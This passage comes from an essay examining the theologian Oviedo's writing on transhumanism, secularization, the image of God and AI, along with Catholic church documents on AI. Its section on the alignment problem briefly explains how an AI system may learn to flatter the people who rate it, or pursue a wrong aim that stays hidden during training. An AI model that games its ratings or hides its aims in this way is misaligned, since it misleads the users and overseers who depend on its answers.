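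He doesn't discuss an uncomfortable consequence of the argument from rationality. If more reason means more likeness to God, people with severe intellectual disabilities would seem to be less like God. González López (2025), in *¿Es posible un transhumanismo cristiano?* (Is a Christian transhumanism possible?), avoids this by basing human dignity on a calling to communion with God, whatever a person's abilities. An enhancement might then be good for someone without making them any more an image of God. Hefner's argument is better than the one from rationality in this respect, since it is about what people may do and doesn't rank them. But it only supports a general permission to create, with no way to judge which creations are good.

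The doctrine of original sin can support enhancement, on the argument that people who know their nature is damaged have a duty to do something about it. Oviedo suggests that accepting the damage as fate would make them more sinful. He mainly means moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people behave better, but he also mentions delaying death. The argument against enhancement is that it repeats the original offense. Adam and Eve wanted to be like God, the builders of Babel wanted to reach heaven, and in both stories people brought suffering on themselves by refusing their limits.

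The appeal to Babel is too broad, because it would also count against vaccines and anesthesia. A better objection, based on original sin, is that the people who design and sell moral enhancements are as flawed as everyone else. A drug that made people more trusting, for example, would help a dictator.

Theologians divide over grace in the same way. Oviedo connects the broad view with the French Jesuit Henri de Lubac, who resisted a sharp separation of the natural from the supernatural. On this view, anything that relieves misery or makes people better, including technology, can count as grace. On the strict view, grace is God's direct gift, given through the sacraments, prayer, scripture and the community of believers. Theologians who hold the strict view will suspect enhancers of Pelagianism, the ancient heresy that people can become good by their own efforts. Oviedo adds that counting technology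 as grace might secularize theology from within.

### Wait and see

Oviedo thinks these disagreements come from two kinds of theology. Theologians who start from the incarnation, God's becoming human, see whatever is good as already sharing in God. Those who start from redemption see most human affairs as corrupt and in need of a rescue only God can provide. Since Christians may hold either view, he argues, they can't settle the question of enhancement in advance. They should perhaps "wait and see", and judge each development by whether its results reflect God's plan. He thinks drawing red lines and rejecting everything in the field isn't the best approach, but he warns that well-meant attempts could have catastrophic consequences. He also argues that theology has a right to be wrong and a duty to correct its mistakes.

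Oviedo's duty to correct mistakes assumes that they can still be corrected. This is true of a drug that people can stop taking. If it dulls their emotions, doctors will notice and withdraw it. But nobody can withdraw a change to the germ line (the sperm, eggs and embryos through which people pass on their genes). The harm might not appear for decades, and by then it could have reached grandchildren who never agreed to the experiment.

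His own church draws a red line at germ-line therapy. The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction on bioethics, allows doctors to alter a patient's non-reproductive cells to treat disease if the risks are proportionate. It calls germ-line therapy illicit in the present state of research, because the risks are not yet fully controllable and would fall on the patient's descendants. The Vatican also objects to the in vitro fertilization involved in treating embryos, and rejects genetic enhancement on broader grounds, such as equality. The argument from risk is a useful model for Oviedo, because it forbids one procedure for a stated reason, and its conclusion could change if the risks did. He could accept such a limit without contradiction, since what he opposes is rejecting the whole field.

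A defender of waiting could reply that bans do irreversible harm too, since a child may die of an inherited disease that a forbidden therapy would have prevented. That is a good reason to keep red lines narrow, but waiting would still expose the first patients to the risk of permanent harm.

More fundamentally, results don't settle disagreements about values. Suppose we waited, and a treatment let people live to 150 in good health. A theologian of incarnation would probably thank God for it, while a theologian of redemption might still see it as society's new way to avoid thinking about death.

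González López instead sets three criteria in advance. An intervention should have a therapeutic purpose and proportionate risks, be just and non-discriminatory, and not offer technology as a substitute for salvation. The first two would help a hospital ethics committee. The third is about the hopes people attach to a device, which could differ between two patients with the same implant.

In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, described the transhumanist quest for immortality on earth as a presumption "both naive and arrogant". This is much harsher than anything in Oviedo's article, but the commission was judging the full transhumanist program, while he set its fantastic parts aside. The report also warns Christians against resigning themselves to every human limitation, which is close to his argument from original sin.

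### What theologians can learn from AI

Oviedo's broadest early statement on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Theology* (Oviedo, 2022), appeared in *Zygon* in December 2022. An article in the same issue by Dorobantu (2022), a theologian in Amsterdam, is dated December 2, two days after ChatGPT's release, so both must have finished writing before ChatGPT came out. Oviedo thinks theologians should first ask what they can learn from AI and how it changes their understanding, rather than begin with what is wrong with it or could go wrong.

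He began by searching the literature. "Artificial Intelligence" brought up 280 entries on *Zygon*'s website, and he also searched Google Scholar for AI together with religion and theology, where only the first pages of results seemed relevant. He sorted what he found into four areas:

- ethical concerns about present and future AI;
- threats of catastrophe, often shaped by science fiction and apocalyptic ideas;
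- questions about human nature, including the imago Dei, whether machines could be persons, and transhumanism;
- the effect of AI on religious faith, and whether AI itself has something magical or religious about it.

Oviedo admits that the review was not very systematic. He gives no rules for including a work and no count for each area, so the list shows what theologians had written about but not how much attention each subject received. In his comments on catastrophe, he argues that Christians have centuries of experience with predictions of the end of the world and can help distinguish real dangers from a literary genre. That experience should help them recognize familiar stories, but they can't judge from it whether a given machine is dangerous, because that depends on how the machine works.

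He divided writers on AI into utopians, who expect it to transform the world, and realists, who stress its limits. He advised theologians to work from what AI could already do, such as spotting tumors, driving cars and holding conversations as chatbots. This protected him from hype, but it meant his conclusions would become outdated as quickly as the technology did.

### The division of tasks

His central proposal grew out of his long study of secularization. Oviedo suspects that technology has weakened religion more than science has, because technology solves problems that religion seemed only to defer to a better time. He cites washing machines and television as technologies that improved ordinary life. AI could extend these improvements to much more of life and reduce religion's role further.

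He proposes that technology handle practical problems and religion handle meaning, purpose and the spiritual side of life. He compares this with religious coping, which works better alongside psychotherapy and good friends than alone. Theologians would help decide what belongs to each and deal with conflicts. He says they should also encourage a healthy reception of new technology, and mentions the campaigns against vaccination as an example of what to avoid.

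He contrasts this with what he calls a hermeneutic of suspicion, a habit of reading technology for its hidden dangers. One of his examples is Deagon, who argues in *The Tools that B(l)ind* (2021) that technology has become a secular substitute for theology and that its hold on people's lives produces "biopolitical violence". But Deagon also proposes a remedy: treating technology as a tool for good within a theological framework, and so building a more charitable community. This is close to Oviedo's own proposal, and the two differ mainly over how much damage technology has already done.

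He also cites a 2003 article by Ilia Delio, an American Franciscan sister, who argued that AI could not offer true intimacy or a real encounter with another. Oviedo remarks that recent interactive robots had led some people to dispute this. By 2022 the article no longer fairly represented Delio's views, and she was more hopeful about AI than Oviedo was. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, Delio (2020) presents AI as the latest extension of human evolution and hopes that, guided by new religious sensibilities, it will help re-enchant the earth.

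Oviedo also wants AI to help people weigh their beliefs. He points out that believers have always had aids, from libraries of arguments to cathedrals and sacred music. He suggests that AI could go further and estimate the probability of Christian beliefs, in the tradition of the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who uses probability to argue for them.

Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if God exists as if he doesn't. Someone who began 50 percent confident that God exists should then be about 91 percent confident, but someone who began at 1 percent should reach only about 9 percent. A machine can do this arithmetic perfectly and catch people's mistakes, but it can't make the two agree on a starting probability, and they may also dispute the figure of ten. Oviedo is more convincing when he recommends AI for finding patterns in thousands of pages of letters and testimonies, because researchers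 can check the results against the texts.

On well-being, he is hopeful about devices that help people with disabilities and about AI that makes electric grids more efficient. He worries about systems that manipulate people through consumerism or biased information. He argues that AI can't reflect on its own purposes, so it needs theology to tell what helps people flourish from what only deceives them. He describes this as more a thesis than an analysis, which is fair. Even if AI needs outside guidance, philosophers, doctors and voters could also provide it. He would answer that theologians work with ultimate distinctions, such as salvation and damnation, but many people affected by AI don't believe in either.

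The division of tasks is sensible advice for a parish that wonders whether to pray for the sick or send them to a doctor. It is less clear for loneliness and grief, which are both practical and spiritual. Oviedo himself departs from it when he brings AI into the weighing of religious beliefs and theologians into the design of sustainable systems. The division also requires someone to decide which tasks belong to which field. Oviedo cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom he reads as making philosophy an organizer of different fields, and he wants theology to share that role. But Habermas had advised philosophers to stop assigning the sciences their places, and engineers are even less likely to accept such direction from theologians.

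Oviedo's proposal also doesn't resolve the worry it began with, and he admits at the end that he has left open how far new technologies are weakening religion. A division of tasks describes how technology and religion ought to cooperate, but people may stop going to church even if everyone agrees with it. He suggests that fear of AI might give religion a larger role. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it, and people who turn to religion out of fear could leave again once they get used to AI.

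## His response to generative AI and the alignment problem since 2023

Oviedo had wanted people to use technology for practical problems and religion for questions of meaning. Chatbots made this division harder to maintain, because people could now ask ChatGPT about grief, guilt or God and get a patient answer at any hour.

Oviedo's approach changed little at first. In March 2023 he wrote a post for FronterasCTR, a blog at Comillas, asking whether theology could learn anything from AI. He thought people would receive AI more positively if they discussed it as part of the dialogue between faith and science instead of as a moral issue. Pablo Damián Oio of the Catholic University of Córdoba, Argentina, quotes the post in *Inteligencia/s humanas y artificiales* (2023).

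He went further in *El impacto plural de la inteligencia artificial en la teología* (The plural impact of artificial intelligence on theology, 2023). The article appeared in an issue of the journal *Razón y Fe* dated late 2023, but he submitted it in March 2024, after more than a year of seeing chatbots in use, and the journal accepted it that April.

He asks whether AI could make Christian faith obsolete by taking over what it does for people, rather than by disproving it. Various regimes have attempted such a replacement since the French Revolution, sometimes by force, and more recently therapy and entertainment have taken over much of the role the churches had left. He writes that anyone who has tried ChatGPT knows it can be a good companion and even an adviser, and he can easily imagine it as a spiritual assistant. He leaves open whether it could make religion teachers in public secondary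 schools redundant.

Oviedo's reply to Peters, about believers who visibly live better, suggests an answer. A chatbot can explain the doctrine of forgiveness, perhaps more clearly than the teacher, but pupils can't watch it forgive anyone.

Oviedo still advises theologians against protest. He thinks they have long distrusted technology, partly because it undermined the idea that tradition is always better, though most clergy then went looking for the best computers and phones.

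### From the literature to his own themes

In February 2024 Oviedo searched the Bodleian Library in Oxford for work on AI, religion and theology published since 2022. He found twenty articles and three books. The recurring subjects were how people relate to intelligent machines, what religious roles the machines might take on, the ethics of actual applications, and the use of AI to study religion.

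Fears of catastrophe, prominent in his 2022 review, are missing from this list. Their absence is surprising, because in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But twenty-three publications are too few to show what theologians in general were thinking.

Oviedo then discusses four themes of his own: the human future, human nature, transcendence, and what AI can show about belief and God.

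Oviedo would reserve the apocalyptic message for when nothing else can be done. Christians could instead see technical progress as bringing the world closer to the Kingdom of God, but he expects most people to see AI as a way to build a better world without religious support. His concern is again secularization, and he says little about whether any particular warning is correct.

On transcendence, he finds scholars split over whether AI completes the disenchantment that Weber described or brings magic back through virtual worlds. He allows that AI may go beyond present reality in some sense, though not in the Christian sense. He thinks it is too early to know whether a "spiritual-chat" would help people's search for God or pervert it.

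On belief, he returns to the programs that check proofs of God's existence. He doubts that believers can take much comfort from a machine's assurance that the ontological argument is valid, and he expects some to object that God should judge AI rather than be judged by it. His newer point is that AI has itself become an object of belief. Some people believe it will save the world and others believe it will destroy it, and he thinks these convictions shape how they approach every other question about AI. This is a good use of his research on believing, although it doesn't show which camp has the better evidence.

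### The alignment problem

Oviedo comes to the alignment problem through the theme of human nature, and he thinks theologians are especially well placed to address it. The problem is hard because developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on something they can measure, such as how highly people rate its answers. The system may then learn to earn high ratings by flattering the people who rate it. A system can also learn the wrong aim and still behave well throughout training, if that aim produces the same behavior as the right one until circumstances change.

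Oviedo takes the term from Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* and uses it in several senses. In the basic sense, AI should stay consistent with the plans and needs of people, including its programmers. He then suggests that it should also fit people's religious or spiritual life. For example, if a grieving widow told a chatbot that she prays for her husband every night, and it gently treated the prayers as a symptom, a psychologist might approve, but the chatbot would be misaligned in Oviedo's broader sense.

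Another sense concerns systems that develop aims and abilities beyond what anyone programmed, which may or may not suit religious people. He is playing here on the word "transcend". He also thinks much of AI ethics can be restated as a question of alignment.

These senses can conflict. A company may plan for its users to spend hours talking to a chatbot when they need sleep or a friend. Even a system that gave each person what they asked for could do harm, because people often want what is bad for them. Theology probably has most to add here. Original sin is partly a doctrine about why human wishes are a poor guide, and Oviedo comes close to applying it when he writes that AI systems reflect both our virtues and our sins. If he is right, alignment requires more than obedience to users.

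At the end of the article, he applies the idea to theology. He proposes that salvation can be understood as an effort of alignment, a search for harmony between God's ways and ours. The Second Vatican Council had already expressed this idea in other terms. In *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (2026), Amo Usanos and Farrugia quote its norm that human activity should follow God's plan and will and agree with the genuine good of humanity.

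The comparison is a poor guide to AI, though, because it reverses who adjusts to whom. In salvation, flawed people adjust to a stronger and perfectly good God, but in AI alignment they want a system that may become stronger than they are to adjust to them. Christians also disagree about what God wills, on war for example, so someone would still have to decide whose interpretation counts.

Oviedo therefore offers a framing but no method for controlling AI. His article doesn't propose a test for misaligned systems or a rule for choosing between people whose values differ, though this is no great fault in a theologian.

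Following Luhmann, Oviedo also calls alignment a new version of contingency. He argues that scientific and technical progress makes events harder to predict, and that the function of religion is to deal with what other parts of society can't manage. This is a stronger form of his old answer to secularization, since the technology that seemed to make religion redundant now creates a need for it. But alignment researchers are trying to make AI more predictable, and the more they succeed, the less religion has to do under this argument. If they fail, a sense of meaning may help people live with the results without making the systems any safer.

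### What remains of the image of God

AI also leads Oviedo to revise his account of the imago Dei. He thinks the reading based on reason is collapsing, because reason now looks like the result of mechanical processes and "loses merit". He prefers not to make predictions about consciousness. He also doubts the reading based on relationship, since machines seem able to relate to people too. That leaves love in a radical sense, including the willingness to sacrifice oneself for others. He can't say what the equivalent would be in a machine, and asks whether it would have to switch itself off.

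By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Oviedo's judgment about reason has held up well. Many people were also confiding in chatbots, which makes his doubt about relationship understandable. Love is harder to test, because a system that lets its operators shut it down may have nothing to lose, or may only be doing what they trained it to do.

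Oviedo gives up the relational reading too easily, since nothing a chatbot does in conversation can threaten a relationship that God began. His alternative also has the same weakness as the argument from reason, because newborns and people with advanced dementia can't sacrifice themselves for anyone.

Hefner's reading of the image of God, which sees humans as created co-creators, is the one that AI strengthens. Making intelligent beings once seemed the height of what God had done, and now humans share in it. Oviedo sees a risk that people might come to regard the new intelligence as a better version of themselves, without their biases and unruly emotions. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dorobantu is less confident about Hefner's reading. He thinks human-level AI would challenge both interpretations based on what humans do in the world and those based on relationship.

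Oviedo responds by describing human beings more fully, including the body, the emotions, social life, the slow forming of beliefs, and a good deal of weakness, which theology expresses most sharply as sin. When people compare themselves with a machine that lacks these "defects", they have to decide whether having them makes a life richer or poorer. He also defends the soul as a symbol of human dignity, and says that only a living human being can have one, while a robot could have at most a functional equivalent. This makes humans unique by definition, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that they are. His appeal to near-death and out-of-body experiences is weaker still, because people dispute what those experiences show.

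He is more persuasive on dependence. He argues that because people increasingly think and act through the internet, social networks and chatbots, the self both expands and becomes more fragile. A teenager whose friends ignore her online may feel that she has lost part of herself. When intelligent systems plan much of a person's life, it also becomes harder to say what that person is responsible for, or whether they can still develop virtues.

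He took up the same subject with Radoslaw Komuda and Sara Lumbreras in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Christian Anthropology* (2024), published in the journal *ET Studies*. They argue that nobody can still think of humans as isolated and self-made, as earlier humanists did, because people depend on their social and technical surroundings. The article's keywords include the image of God, original sin and grace, the three doctrines he had earlier applied to transhumanism. They also ask whether AI will improve the human condition, as many earlier technologies did, or lead to "uncertain, but probably darker, consequences" for freedom, dignity and excellence. The second possibility is gloomier than the tone of Oviedo's 2022 article in *Zygon*.

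Oviedo has always objected to seeing people as isolated individuals, but that doesn't commit him to welcoming their dependence on a product. Depending on a product is different from depending on a neighbor, because a neighbor can need help in return, and a company can withdraw its product or change it overnight.

Oviedo concludes that people must decide what kind of human being they want before they can settle the ethics of AI. He favors the Christian view of humans as fallible, free, dependent on God and redeemed by grace, and suspects that people with a weaker or more secular view will be less able to cope. Researchers could partly test that suspicion with surveys like those he has used to study coping, for instance by following believers and nonbelievers to see who becomes dependent on chatbots.

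### Whether theologians should join the debate

In the *Razón y Fe* article, Oviedo writes that theologians who enter debates like this one have often repeated commonplaces and issued obvious warnings that didn't need to come from a theologian. On economics and sustainability, they often ignored how complicated the problems were. He thinks theologians should take part only if they are well informed, and that they may do more good by encouraging people and inviting them to accept the help of grace than by adding cautious judgments.

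He illustrates this with a story about some Swedish Lutheran bishops who discussed climate change on a retreat in Assisi. One of them had asked a friend, an expert in environmental risk, what the church could do. The friend told him to keep celebrating the Eucharist and praying, because otherwise things might get even worse. Oviedo admits that this may seem too little, but he suggests that the best response to the threats people predict from AI may be "less theological and more liturgical", provided that those who pray understand the problem. The suggestion is appealingly modest, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that theology can address alignment in a special way.

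He has continued to speak on the subject. According to the University of Deusto's *Deusto analyzes the impact of Artificial Intelligence on Theology* (2025), he was scheduled to be in Bilbao on March 27 to lead a seminar for people with theological training and give a public lecture on AI and the Christian view of the person, with special attention to alignment. Lumbreras was to speak the day before.

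Later that year he took a more ambitious view of theology in *Can Theology Effect Change?* (2025), the abstract for a seminar at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. He concedes that many people, even within the Church, doubt theology's usefulness, but he imagines a reshaped theology that could help correct bad trends in medicine, education and democracy. He gives anxiety about AI as a recent example of where theology might offer meaning and hope, beyond "mere ethical commentary". He also wants theologians to help develop the beliefs "most suited to our present context".

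That last phrase is open to Peters's old complaint about pragmatism. If advanced AI is dangerous, some of the anxiety is justified, and a theologian who wants to offer hope needs to know how much of it is.

### The Vatican and other readers

Church leaders in Rome were also addressing AI in these years, with more attention to rules. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis, makes demands more concrete than anything in Oviedo's article. Periódico Avenida (2025) reported that the Vatican wanted guarantees that no military technology could decide on its own whom to shoot, and that algorithms would not make the final decisions in courts, banks or insurance companies.

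In a September 2025 address published by the Vatican (2025), Pope Leo XIV said that an exclusively ethical approach to AI is not enough, and that ethics has to rest on a view of what a human being is. Oviedo had made almost the same argument the year before. The similarity is not evidence of influence, since starting from the human person is a familiar Catholic approach.

Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* followed on May 25, 2026. Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026) describes it as a call, roughly 42,000 words long, to protect human dignity and the most vulnerable people. Amo Usanos and Farrugia find in it both a critique of technocracy and a more theological reflection on human beings. In the theological reflection, Leo writes that technical innovation can be a way of participating in God's creation, which is close to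 Hefner's idea, and that humans transcend themselves by finding fulfillment in love. Oviedo had relied on both ideas. Oviedo differs from Leo mainly in emphasis, saying much less about who holds power over the technology.

Other Catholic writing is blunter about the most advanced systems. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* includes a demand that nobody develop superintelligence without clear public consent and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. It also rules out legal rights for AI systems. A government could write such conditions into law, but Oviedo's account of alignment offers little that a government could enforce.

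So far, other writers seem to have cited Oviedo's work on AI more than they have argued with it. Torres-Chavarría and Franco-Fernández list the *Razón y Fe* article among their references in *La inteligencia artificial en la teología y espiritualidad* (2026). Oio, who quoted the 2023 blog post with approval, disagrees with Oviedo on a central point without remarking on it. Oio writes that intellectual capacity essentially distinguishes each person, and looks to psychological theories of intelligence for a possible meeting place between humans and God. In the article printed immediately before Oio's, Oviedo treats reason as no longer a human privilege.
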